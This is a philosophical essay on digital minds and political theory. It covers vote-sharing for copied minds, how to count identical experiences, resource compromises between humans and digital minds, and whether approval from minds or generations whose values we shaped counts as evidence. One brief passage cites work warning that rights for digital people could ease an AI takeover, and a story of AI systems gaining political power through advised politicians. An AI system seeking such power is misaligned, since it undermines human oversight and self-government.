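Parents can't do much to swing an election by having children, who take about eighteen years to reach voting age and may disagree with them, but someone who copied a digital mind would not have to wait. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) acknowledges that digital minds remain largely hypothetical. It forecasts their number by looking for systems with traits that make them seem to matter morally, because those traits are easier to recognise than whether a system really does matter. An electoral roll that included digital minds might have to use the same traits to decide which systems to list.

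Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. People can keep building hardware as long as the minds that run on it earn enough to pay for it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen in a fraction of a lifetime. If a million digital minds doubled in number every month, they would outnumber the 8.2 billion people now alive in the fourteenth month. Their owners could also delete old minds and immediately replace them with the newest version, so few of the minds that voted in one election might still exist at the next.

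Shulman and Bostrom conclude that democratic principles would entitle these minds, as "an enormous supermajority of the population", to political control, including control of welfare payments and property law. They separate the question of whether to create such minds from the question of how to treat them once they exist. After that, the fact that we chose to create them no longer helps our case. A simple utilitarian who thought they would make better use of resources would have to hand over everything we have. Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings with greater status, power or capacity for well-being than ours. The prospect of a majority's power can be a reason not to create it, but a majority that does not yet exist cannot justify its own creation.

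Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the law could require a person who makes copies of herself to share her vote with them. Suppose a town would vote 600 to 400 to leave its river open rather than pipe it, and one of the 400 is a digital mind called Ada. She makes 999 copies of herself, who all agree with her. If each copy has a full vote, the town pipes the river by 1,399 to 600. If Ada has to share her vote, each of the thousand Adas has a thousandth of a vote, and the result stays at 600 to 400. If 300 of them later change their minds, the result becomes 600.3 to 399.7.

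The rule removes any electoral reason to make copies, because it fixes the total weight before anyone knows how many minds will share it. It works like giving equal weight to each generation, however large. But after twenty years, each copy may have her own job, friends and house by the river, and a poisoned river would make her as ill as her neighbours. She would still have a thousandth of their say, because of a decision Ada made. We could give each copy a full vote after a waiting period, as we do with children, but then Ada could still gain votes by making copies and waiting. The rule also doesn't cover minds that a company designs from scratch, since the company has no vote to share with them.

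Shulman and Bostrom offer vote-sharing only as an example of how a constitution might adapt. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), a later list of tentative claims, makes the more general point that if anyone can manufacture loyal supporters for any cause, a society has to either change one person, one vote or restrict the making of new minds. Either way, the law has to settle how much influence new minds may have, and it has to do so before they can vote on the question.

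### What a thousand copies count as

It is also unclear whether a thousand exact copies of a mind should count as a thousand. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences or share one. He argues that they have two. If they shared one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so the pain would give us no reason not to make the copy. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible state of a human brain already exists somewhere, and on the one-experience view nothing we did could cause any pain. That view also implies that your brain might stop producing experiences tonight because it had entered a state that another brain, in a distant galaxy, had already been in.

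Bostrom sets aside whether the two brains would belong to one person or two, and he and Shulman say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. So the right number depends on why we are counting. If Ada and her 999 copies are all in the same pain, someone adding up suffering should count a thousand pains. But if they all reached the same opinion about rivers by the same reasoning, they are only one judge, and neither count settles how many votes they should get.

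Even the number of experiences might not be a whole number. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, with an insulating sheet dividing every wire and component lengthways. If the insulation is perfect, there are two computers and two minds. If signals sometimes cross the sheet at random, he argues that in some cases there is a fractional number of identical experiences. A rule of one vote per stream of experience would then be hard to apply.

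Designers could also choose how large and how fast a mind is. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than ours, so one of them might live through a thousand years of experience in a calendar year. They also note that if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, building vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare. A majority of minds might therefore have a minority of the experience, so the choice between counting minds and counting experience could largely determine which group is the majority.

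Bostrom and Shulman come close to the argument from numbers when they say that, on theories that value satisfied preferences, the preferences of remote AIs may count for a lot because there may be so many of them. But if those AIs are our successors, we may decide how many of them there are. Counting them in advance would give the most weight to whichever preferences we were going to copy most often.

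### Equal status without equal votes

Shulman and Bostrom take two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both concern beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, how they came into existence doesn't affect their moral status either.

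Bostrom and Shulman deny that equal moral status always brings an equal vote. If it did, Ada's copies would control the town. They think we may give a life-saving treatment to a younger person rather than an older one of equal status, because the younger person will benefit more. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally, to reduce the incentive to make them. They test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for human beings in similar circumstances. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably restrict how many they had.

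They take the test seriously because they worry that a special privilege for humans might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Limits on making copies seem to pass it, but it is less clear that limits on the votes of existing copies do. If a couple broke a law about family size, most of us would rather fine the parents than take away their child's vote when she grew up.

The two principles also settle less than they seem to. A critical commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that the substrate principle applies only to minds that have the same conscious experience. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biological neurons can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

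In *Personhood in the Intelligence Age*, the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque (2026) rejects the idea behind the ontogeny principle. He argues that personhood depends on the kind of beginning a being had and on whether it belongs to a line that a community protects as its own. He notes that newborns have it without earning it. On this view, no amount of copying produces a voter. But a copied mind that thought and felt exactly as we do would also count for nothing, and people have often used ancestry to exclude other human beings.

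Recent work on political rights mostly tries to separate protecting digital minds from giving them power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and perhaps sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The forum post *personhood for digital minds is good* favours economic rights without the vote, like those of a corporation. It says we do not yet have the tools to handle "sybil attacks from copied minds", in which one actor gains influence by appearing as many.

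The argument for votes is a good one in the individual case. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that Emma is wronged by being subject to laws and norms she has no say in, because rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say in arrangements that affect them. This argument doesn't depend on how many Emmas there are, so if it justifies a vote for one of them, it seems to justify a vote for all. The paper predicts that there would be a huge number.

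Stricter conditions for membership would not solve this. Beckman and Rosenberg (2022) argue that an AI's membership depends on whether it is an agent or has moral standing, and not only on whether it is affected by a state's decisions or subject to them. If Ada passes that test, so do her copies. We also cannot assume that digital minds will want to vote. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists the possibility that some will have no interest in politics and that companies will train others not to claim rights.

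AI systems may also gain political influence before they can vote. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells a story in which AI systems cannot stand for election, so they advise human politicians who all but promise to follow their advice. Some countries later grant AI systems individual rights and let them hold office. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, and a survey chapter, *AI and Political Theory* (2026), still describes AI rights as a contested possibility.

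### Dividing resources instead of counting heads

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that does not depend on votes. They compare giving all resources to humans, all to digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If the economy were a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's entire economy.

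*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Bostrom and Shulman never explain the 90%. The idea is presumably that extra wealth does less and less for people who already live very well. But the commentary adds that Bostrom himself once suggested that future humans might find new and expensive ways to live better. In their later list, Bostrom and Shulman also mention a larger share for humanity, perhaps 10%, though they think the case for it is weaker than the case for guaranteeing everyone a fantastically good life. They would also set aside part of humanity's portion for the dead, perhaps more than 1%.

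None of these shares comes from a headcount. Newberry's scenario for Earth with digital minds has 10¹⁴ lives a century, so ten billion humans would make up 0.01% of the population, which happens to be the share of resources the compromise gives them. If the digital minds then multiplied a thousandfold, humans would fall to 0.00001% of the population but keep the same share of resources. The agreement protects humans only if that share does not depend on the number of digital minds.

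Dividing resources is easier than settling a disagreement about values. If there are enough rivers, we can leave some wild and pipe the rest, and many people on both sides might accept that. But someone who thinks slavery is wrong could not agree to abolish it in only 0.01% of the world.

A compromise also has to last after one side vastly outnumbers the other. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we might create a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the compromise and would design their successors to want the same. These minds might sincerely approve of it by an enormous margin, but we would have chosen to create them because we knew they would approve.

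## Does later people's approval count if we shaped what they value?

The digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would sincerely approve of it because we would have designed them to. Parents and schools shape the values of every generation of children in a similar way, though much less precisely. If people alive now can shape what later people value, they can also shape how those people judge the outcome, so it is unclear how much that judgment should count.

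### The indoctrination problem

Norton et al. (1998) describe conventional economics as resting on consumer sovereignty, the assumption that tastes are given and that the economic problem is to satisfy them as well as possible. This assumption is reasonable for a shop deciding what to stock next week, but it is strange over a century, because future people have not formed their tastes yet and we will help to form them.

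Norton (1992), in *Sustainability, Human Welfare, and Ecosystem Health*, groups together definitions of sustainability, such as the United Nations' Brundtland Commission's, that treat it as a relationship between the welfare of present and future people. If welfare means getting what one prefers, we can keep later people's welfare up either by leaving them what they will want or by teaching them to want what we leave. Norton, an environmental philosopher, called the second possibility the indoctrination problem. Suppose we pipe every river and teach children that pipes are cleaner and safer. People in 2300 get exactly the rivers they want, so by this standard we have treated them perfectly well.

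Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, considers the problem for two generations. The first must leave the second prospects for well-being at least as good as those it inherited, where well-being means satisfying the preferences a person would have after calm and informed reflection. A preference is cheap if satisfying it takes few scarce resources. A love of sunsets is cheap in this sense, but not worthless. When resources are scarce, people with cheap preferences are more likely to get what they want. The first generation may therefore instil such preferences in the second, and must do so if there is no other way to maintain the second's prospects.

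Suppose each generation is owed equal satisfaction. The first generation then owes the second less if it teaches the second to be content with less, and the more effective the teaching, the less it owes. For example, suppose two generations of equal size share 100 units of a resource. If they have the same tastes, each gets 50. If the first teaches the second to be just as satisfied with two-fifths as much, it can keep about 71 units and leave 29. If it teaches the second to be just as satisfied with a hundredth as much, it can keep about 99.

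Zwarthoed compares this to the Thénardiers in *Les Misérables*, who raise Cosette in hardship while living comfortably themselves. One of her replies is that it is hard to teach frugality without practising it. She quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who wears a watch his children would not dream of wearing. But she admits that this reply gives no reason to live frugally to people who neither have nor teach children.

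Her argument covers only people's preferences about what happens to themselves. We could win later people's approval even more easily by shaping their values. People who want clean water will still need some, however modest their tastes, but we could get them to think well of us without leaving them anything.

### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* that a generation able to form its successors' minds would rule them. He held that what we call man's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. The owners of an aeroplane, for example, can use it to carry other people or to bomb them. Contraception gives the living power over who will be born. In the long term, Lewis argued, power over nature is the power of earlier people over later ones.

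Every generation has a little power to shape its descendants, and by rebelling against tradition it limits the power of the generations before it. But if one generation could give its descendants any character it liked, everyone born afterwards would be subject to it. They might have wonderful machines, but that generation would have decided how they used them. A small group within it, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would make these decisions. He described the result as "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

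According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the living can influence what later people do by affecting their desires, and the imbalance of power between the living and remote future people is permanent, whereas power relations among contemporaries can change. Beckman and Gosseries both argue that we do not rule distant generations because they can repeal our laws. Our influence over their desires weakens this argument, since a power of repeal protects only people who might want to use it. A generation that taught its descendants to revere its constitution could preserve it without making it hard to amend.

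Lewis's scenario also undermines the argument from numbers. If billions of people got their opinions from a few hundred conditioners, their agreement shows what the conditioners thought, or perhaps only what the conditioners found it convenient for others to think.

Lewis himself drew a different conclusion because he believed in an objective morality, which he found in many traditions and called the Tao. Teachers who believe in it answer to the same standard as their pupils, and he compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. He compared teachers who do not believe in it to poultry-keepers. In his example, a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country is passing on what he takes to be the truth if he believes it, but producing propaganda if he merely finds it useful for sons to believe it. The conditioners could not even consult their sense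 of duty, because they would also have to decide whether people should go on having one. Lewis expected them to fall back on whatever they happened to want.

In an essay on the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls Lewis's reasoning often sloppy but takes the worry seriously, because advanced AI could put some people now alive in a similar position. AI alignment researchers try to give AI systems the values their makers intend. Carlsmith argues that they cannot simply leave those values to nature, because nature supplies no obvious default and the easiest options might be disastrous. He adds that even if the whole world democratically chose the values that guide the future, the people choosing would be few compared with the beings they influenced. Asking those beings would not correct this, since their answers would depend on what we had chosen.

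Carlsmith suspects Lewis would still see tyranny if the conditioners instilled honour and benevolence but regarded these as only their own preferences. That is hard to accept. If two mothers raise their daughters to be kind in the same way, and only one mother believes in objective morality, the other's daughter has no more reason to complain. In other cases, Lewis's test is too lenient. A Roman who sincerely believed that some people were natural slaves, and taught his son so, would pass it because he was not producing propaganda, but his son's agreement is very weak evidence that slavery was right.

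Nobody yet has the power Lewis feared. He thought earlier educational theorists, including Plato and Locke, had achieved very little of what they attempted, and he credited the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children. Influence also fades. If each generation kept nine-tenths of what its parents had taught it, people in 2300, about eleven generations from now, would keep a little under a third of what we taught our children. After a hundred generations, people would keep about one part in 38,000. Unless some technology made values much more stable, most of a hundred trillion later people would get their values from other people or from processes nobody chose. So the objection that we shaped their values applies most strongly to people in the near future and to minds we can design.

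### Desires we create in order to satisfy them

Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what is available. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian who counts preferences will conclude that he loses nothing by going without. Elster thought this made satisfied preferences a poor test of a social arrangement, because the arrangement may have produced the preferences. He distinguished the fox, whose preferences change without his noticing, from people like the Stoics, who deliberately train themselves to want less for reasons they can state.

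This explains what is wrong when a riverside town loses its river and the residents tell themselves that they never liked it. Its implications for people in 2300 who have never seen a wild river are less clear, because they did not suppress an earlier wish for one. We can hardly dismiss their taste for pipes just because they grew up with them, since many of us love rivers for the same reason.

Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* that does not depend on an earlier wish. He imagines making you addicted to a drug and giving you a lifetime's supply. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though going without would soon hurt. If we judge a life by adding up satisfied desires, he has greatly benefited you, because you now satisfy a very strong desire every day, but almost nobody would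 want this. Parfit suggested that a better theory would count only our preferences about our lives as a whole, and most of us would prefer a life without the addiction.

That works when there is someone to ask beforehand, but a person we created with the addiction would have no earlier outlook from which to refuse it. If we also made her prefer a life of addiction, Parfit's better theory would count her as well off.

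Christoph Fehige went further and denied that we do any good by creating a preference and satisfying it. Suppose we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. On Fehige's view, this does no good, because an unsatisfied preference is bad but having a satisfied one is no better than not having it at all. If he is right, a trillion people who want piped rivers and get them add nothing to the value of the future, so their satisfaction gives us no reason to bring them about. But his view applies to ordinary preferences as well as to ones we create. It implies that someone who gets everything she wants except a window seat would have been better off never living, because she has one frustrated preference instead of none. Most people will find that too implausible to accept, even if the view explains what is odd about Kate's case.

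A third approach restricts which preferences we may instil. Educators might teach children to be content with worthless circumstances, a worry that Zwarthoed finds in Krister Bykvist's work on preference formation and justice between generations. Bykvist and other philosophers would require the preferences we instil to be compatible with some objective account of what is good for people.

This approach deals with the cases of the drug and the red tree, but it means that preferences no longer settle what is good for people. If we know that wild rivers enrich a life, then teaching children not to miss them deprives them of something, even if all of them deny it. If we don't know that, we cannot use this approach to decide what to teach. Asking people in 2300 whether our lessons have left them satisfied doesn't help in either case.

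### Minds that are easy to please

People need food and company however we bring them up. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers of digital minds may have no such limits. A designer could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. If a preference is just a state that helps to explain goal-directed behaviour, such minds could have preferences whether or not they were conscious.

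A theory could rule out sadistic preferences, or unreasonable ones such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. It could also require the mind to endorse its preference, perhaps by wanting to have it, or to feel joy when the preference is satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet such requirements. If the theory required the things people usually want, such as love, knowledge and achievement, designers could supply close equivalents in virtual reality.

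They might also make the preferences extremely strong, but then we would again need a way to compare the strength of preferences between minds. Some proposals deal with this by giving every agent equal influence, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person.

Suppose someone builds a trillion minds that want the red button pressed, and then presses it. Elster's idea does not apply, because the minds have not given up any earlier wish. Parfit's better theory gives no grounds for objecting if they prefer to live this way. Fehige would say that nothing of value has happened, and Bykvist's restriction would exclude the preference if pressing the button is worthless. Only theories that consider more than what the minds themselves think give grounds for objecting.

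Minds designed to care only about buttons would have no opinion about how the future should go, but their designer could just as easily make them care about rivers. If she built a trillion minds that wanted every river piped, we would learn only that she wanted the rivers piped, or wanted us to think that a trillion others did.

### Designing minds that consent

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we may engineer new minds to support rights and privileges for the humans who came before them. They think this arrangement could be defensible, and compare it to the common view that we may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They say the case is stronger if the new minds endorse the arrangement.

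The procedure worries them more. All human cultures try to teach children respect for parents and institutions, and few people object. A proposal to instil the same respect by altering sperm and eggs would be more controversial, even if the technique were safe and available to everyone. It would bypass the child's mind and will, because it would act before she existed.

They give two reasons why digital minds may be different, without claiming to settle the question. First, there may be no default to fall back on. Someone who builds a mind has to train it on some objective, so she may as well choose one with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might feel guilty or thwarted when her other inclinations conflicted with those her parents had installed. A digital mind could be more unified, or its designers could add concern for humans with a "light touch" that left the rest of the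 mind unchanged.

Designers cannot avoid choosing, as the first reason shows, but their choices can still be unfair. For example, someone who has to appoint a jury should not choose her brothers.

The second is a good reason to think that the minds would not suffer, but it makes their approval worth less as a judgement on the arrangement. A child's acceptance of what her parents taught her means something partly because there was more to her than their teaching, and that part could have objected. If designers remove everything that could object, they remove both the guilt and the chance of an honest complaint. Shaping the minds less would leave them freer to judge, but also more likely to turn against the arrangement one day, which is what the designers were trying to prevent.

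So the minds' consent cannot justify the arrangement, though their contentment matters a good deal, because a mind that hated the compromise would be worse off under it than one that liked it. Whether the terms are fair depends on what the minds give up and what they get, and we would have to judge that ourselves before we built them.

### Nobody chooses her own upbringing

An obvious reply is that upbringing and experience shape everyone's values. A woman may vote to save a river because her parents took her canoeing on it every summer, and nobody suggests that her vote should count for less.

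Zwarthoed gives a version of this reply. Parents cannot help shaping children's tastes, since they choose the food, the clothes and the toys. She thinks consumerism is the default today, so the choice is between encouraging cheap tastes and encouraging expensive ones. She cites research which found that children under eight did not understand that television advertisements were trying to sell them something, and thought them funny and informative. If this kind of influence disqualified people's values, it would disqualify ours too.

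The canoeist's vote counts fully because she has a claim to a say in how her town is run. That claim does not depend on where she got her opinions, and neither does a generation's right to run its own century. But the source of someone's opinions does matter when we treat their approval as evidence. A father who has taught his daughter that he is a great poet cannot cite her admiration as proof. Judges in custody disputes take a child's wishes seriously but also ask whether a parent has coached the child.

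If we shaped what later people value, how much that weakens their approval as evidence depends on how we did it. Suppose that, before hearing from anyone in 2300, we think piping the rivers is equally likely to be a good or a bad decision by some standard we accept. The figures in this table are invented.

| How she grew up | Approves if the decision was good | Approves if it was bad | Chance it was good if she approves | Chance it was good if she disapproves |
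|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to influence her view | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Teachers favoured the pipes but taught her to question them | 90% | 45% | 67% | 15% |
| Teachers conditioned her to approve | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

The conditioned woman would have approved of the pipes whatever they were like, so her approval is no evidence that they are good, and neither would be the approval of a trillion people like her. The approval of the woman with questioning teachers is some evidence, though weaker than it would have been without their influence. Her disapproval would be stronger evidence, because it would go against her schooling.

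### Education and manufacture

Lewis looked for the difference between these two women in their teachers' motives. Motives matter a little, because when a sincere teacher passes on a view, at least one person has judged it to be true. If the teacher only found it useful, perhaps no one has. But a sincere fanatic can condition children as thoroughly as a cynic can.

Giving reasons is a better sign that later approval counts, because a pupil who knows why her teachers believe something can notice when the reasons fail. But propaganda also contains reasons, and they can be one-sided. Children in a society that has put its rivers in underground pipes might learn about every drowning and never hear of anyone who enjoyed a swim.

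The most important difference seems to be whether the pupil could come to think otherwise. Zwarthoed contrasts conditioning with what she calls liberal education, which includes the skills of critical reflection. She borrows Matthew Clayton's distinction between autonomy as a precondition and autonomy as an end-state. If it is a precondition, educators must not give children any values they have not chosen, which is impossible with habits such as what to eat. If it is an end-state, educators may give children frugal habits as long as they also teach them to question those habits and to give them up if they wish.

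She asks why someone who cares only about well-being should prefer liberal education, since conditioned people would be more reliably content. One answer, which she takes from Joseph Raz, is that people in a fast-changing society do better if they can revise their aims. Another is that our lives go better when we endorse them. Ronald Dworkin held that something adds value to a person's life only if they endorse it.

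But educators might be able to teach people to endorse a preference as well as to have it. Zwarthoed replies, first, that people's bodies and characters differ in ways that teaching cannot change. She imagines people who have learned to like a vegan diet and then lose the ability to digest plant protein properly. If their teachers have made them ashamed to eat meat, they will stay unwell. Her second reply is that children also learn some things that are bad for them from churches, companies and relatives, and conditioning strong enough to protect one lesson would stop them from questioning the others.

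Both replies are convincing about human children but don't help much with digital minds, because a designer could give a mind a constitution that suited its preferences and control everything it learned. Someone who cared only about whether minds got what they wanted would then have little reason to let them reconsider what they wanted.

Zwarthoed's argument implies that the first generation must leave the second more than it needs to satisfy its cheap tastes, because the ability to revise a preference is of little use without something else to choose. Variety matters more than quantity. Following Raz, she says that a choice between a flat in the city and a cottage in the country is more meaningful than a choice among many similar houses. She therefore answers the charge of unfairness by saying that the first generation may save somewhat less than it otherwise would, but may not use up everything.

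Later people's approval tells us more if they have experienced the alternative. Suppose we teach children to like piped rivers but keep a few wild ones, and people in 2300 visit the wild rivers and still prefer the pipes. Their preference would deserve a good deal more respect than that of people who had seen wild rivers only in photographs. Keeping some rivers wild would also make it easier for later people to disagree with us.

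### Choosing for one's later self

A single person can face the same problem. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses decisions that we can expect to change our values, such as adopting a child or emigrating. Some people who were fairly indifferent to having children become completely devoted parents. Should someone making such a decision go by the values she has now, or by those she expects to have afterwards?

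Pettigrew answers by treating a person as a group of selves, past, present and future, with different values. The present self decides for the group. Because her decision affects the future selves, she must give their values some weight, though she may be allowed to give her own a bit more. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. He does not think these obligations fix exactly how much weight each self gets, so it can be rational to adopt a child one does not currently want.

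Suppose that a woman of thirty rates adopting a child at 3 out of 10 and remaining childless at 6. If she adopts, her later self will rate that life at 9. If she doesn't, her later self will rate the childless life at 7. Let *w* be the weight on her present values and 1 − *w* the weight on her later ones, and leave her past selves aside. Then the two options score:

Adopting: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

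Remaining childless: 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*

Adopting scores higher if *w* is below 0.4. This assumes that her present and later selves use the scale the same way, which is hard to check.

Counting selves cannot tell us how much her present values matter, because the result depends on how we divide up her life. With fifty years ahead of her and one self for each year, *w* would be about 0.02. With one self for each day, it would be about 0.00005. Her present self would hardly count in either case. Her later selves' approval cannot settle which choice to make either, because both choices are likely to produce selves who are pleased with them. She would do better to ask why her values would change. If she would come to love the child because she had got to know him, that is a reason to trust her later view.

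Suppose the choice is about a pill instead of a child, and the pill would make her delight in counting blades of grass. She rates that life at 0 now and would rate it at 10 after the pill. Taking it scores 10(1 − *w*), which beats remaining as she is if *w* is below a third. Under a rule that gave each year of her life equal weight, she should take it. Most of us would refuse, even if the pill also made people live longer and so gave them more years of enjoying the counting.

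The pill example supports later values more strongly than the case of generations does, because the woman chooses for herself and will be the one who spends her life on the lawn. When we decide what later people will value, they have no part in the choice, and we may benefit from it. If a friend hid the pill from her and she thanked him at eighty, we would probably think he had done the right thing, but she would also have thanked him if he had slipped it into her tea.

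## Does a majority's view count for less if competition selected its values?

A value can spread among later people without anyone teaching it to them or designing them to hold it. Suppose a few families in a country where most people love rivers prefer to pipe their rivers and build houses on the dry land. The extra room lets them raise more children, who grow up in the piped districts and agree with their parents. Some centuries later, most people want rivers piped, even though nobody has changed their mind.

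Selection is the process by which values become common because their holders multiply, persist or persuade more than others. Of these, only persuasion gives good arguments a chance to matter, so if the majority in 2300 grew because its members multiplied or persisted more, its size may be very weak evidence of the merits of its view.

### How a minority becomes a majority

Suppose the pipers start as 1% of the population and grow by 2% a year, while everyone else grows by 1%. Each year the ratio of pipers to others rises by a factor of 1.02/1.01. After *t* years the ratio is (1/99) × (1.02/1.01)ᵗ.

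| Years | Pipers per 100 others | Pipers' share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 19 | 16% |
| 500 | 139 | 58% |
| 700 | 999 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 19,200 | 99.5% |

The pipers become the majority after about 466 years. The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates. If the pipers grew by 0.5% a year while everyone else shrank by 0.5%, the shares would be nearly the same, so a minority can become the majority in a population that isn't growing.

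Wealth can follow the same arithmetic. If everyone earns a 5% return and one group spends four-fifths of that return while another spends three-fifths, their fortunes grow by 1% and 2% a year. Values that make people thrifty would then gain influence wherever money buys it. Longer lives also increase a group's numbers. Two groups with a hundred births a year each would number 8,000 and 16,000 if people in the first lived for 80 years and people in the second for 160. Digital minds could make these shifts much faster. If 1% of them doubled in number every month and the rest every two months, the faster group would be the majority in a little over a year.

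A value can spread with a growing group without having caused the group's growth. In the example, piping rivers gave families more room. But a group might have many children for religious reasons and happen to dislike rivers, and its view of rivers would spread just as fast.

The table assumes that growth rates stay constant for a thousand years. Starting from today's population, that would produce about 33,000 trillion people, or 220 for every square metre of land. Growth on Earth would stop long before then, but the takeover could continue. If crowding lowered both groups' growth rates by the same amount, the pipers' share of the population would keep rising. If the pipers' advantage came from having spare land to build on, it would end when the land ran out.

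The table also assumes that children always share their parents' view. Suppose instead that 0.5% of the pipers change their minds each year, or about one in eight over a 25-year generation, and nobody converts the other way. The pipers' share would then be about 9% after 500 years and 36% after a thousand, and it would never reach half. If 1% of them left each year, their share would shrink from the start.

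Conversion can also sustain a value whose holders have no children. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, recruited several thousand members in nineteenth-century America but have nearly died out since. Opposition to slavery spread much more widely, and its spread did not depend on abolitionists having more children than slaveholders.

### What competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that we cannot assume evolution leads to better forms of life. He describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but eliminates what we care about.

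In the first, minds run on computers and can rent specialised modules for particular tasks, such as arithmetic. If renting is cheaper for every task, including planning and making decisions, minds that outsource everything will displace those that think for themselves. The economy could then thrive with nobody conscious in it.

In the second future, competition removes play. People spend a lot of time on jokes, music, games, friendship and love. Some of this may have evolved as display, since a good dancer shows that she is healthy and has energy to spare. A mind would gain nothing by dancing if others could inspect its abilities directly, and minds that only worked would grow faster than minds with hobbies.

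Bostrom points out that the losers of a competition may die out, or may only become a smaller share of the whole. In the growth example, people who love wild rivers fall to 42% of the population after 500 years, but their number rises from about 8 billion to more than a trillion. This is hardly a disaster if we value such people existing and living well. It becomes one if the majority takes their resources, or if we judge how well things have gone by the majority's values.

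If the modules aren't conscious and don't matter morally, they aren't future beings in the relevant sense and have no claim on us, however many there are. But minds that only work could well be conscious, and they might sincerely think that music was a waste of time. That belief could be the reason there were so many of them.

Bostrom proposes changing which traits competition favors. A government could tax the single-minded workers and support people with other interests, but it would fall behind governments that didn't. He therefore thinks lasting control of evolution would require a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government or something much worse.

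*The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) describes a milder version that may already be happening. Competing organisations come to pursue proxies, simple indicators that stand in for their real goals, and the organisations best at this become common. Tan argues that this process removes the variety that adaptation and human flourishing depend on, in academia, urban design and pop culture. The article is a perspective piece and does not measure the effect, but the mechanism is familiar. Anyone who judged the results by the surviving organisations' own indicators would find them excellent.

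### Have descendants ever shared their ancestors' values?

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who worry about such futures are holding them to a standard that no future would have met. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly follows economic change. Hanson expects economic change to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, with or without advanced AI.

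Hanson concludes that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. He adds that most people would have voted against most of the changes we have seen if they had understood what was coming. On this view, we owe some of our progress to our ancestors' ignorance of it, and seeing the future clearly is dangerous because we may then prevent it. According to seminar notes from the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson also thinks that people keep the peace through norms and laws and have never needed identical values to do so.

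Hanson develops the point with a family example in *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard. A grocer whose family has run the same shop for ten generations may feel betrayed when his children go into software, and most of us think he should get over it. But Hanson accepts that most parents would reject their children if they changed too much, for instance by becoming committed Nazis. Many readers of his book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of copied human minds, told him that those descendants had already changed too much.

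Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases two of Hanson's debates on the subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues that an ancient Greek who got over the shock of our world would approve of much of it, and on reflection would come to reject slavery. Hanson answers that the visitor would probably dislike how we have abandoned his gods, talk back to our elders and care more about romance than family duty. Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He trusts the way human cultures have adapted so far, but thinks this depends on our being biological.

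In the other debate, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that we could let superficial values change and keep the core. Hanson asks her how to tell which is which. Someone might not mind losing a song as long as people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as there was music, or losing music as long as people still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. He sees no principle for where to stop. Grace replies that a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger went up would contain nothing she cares about, even if she can't say exactly what she does care about. That seems right, because we can recognize a clear case without knowing exactly where the boundary lies.

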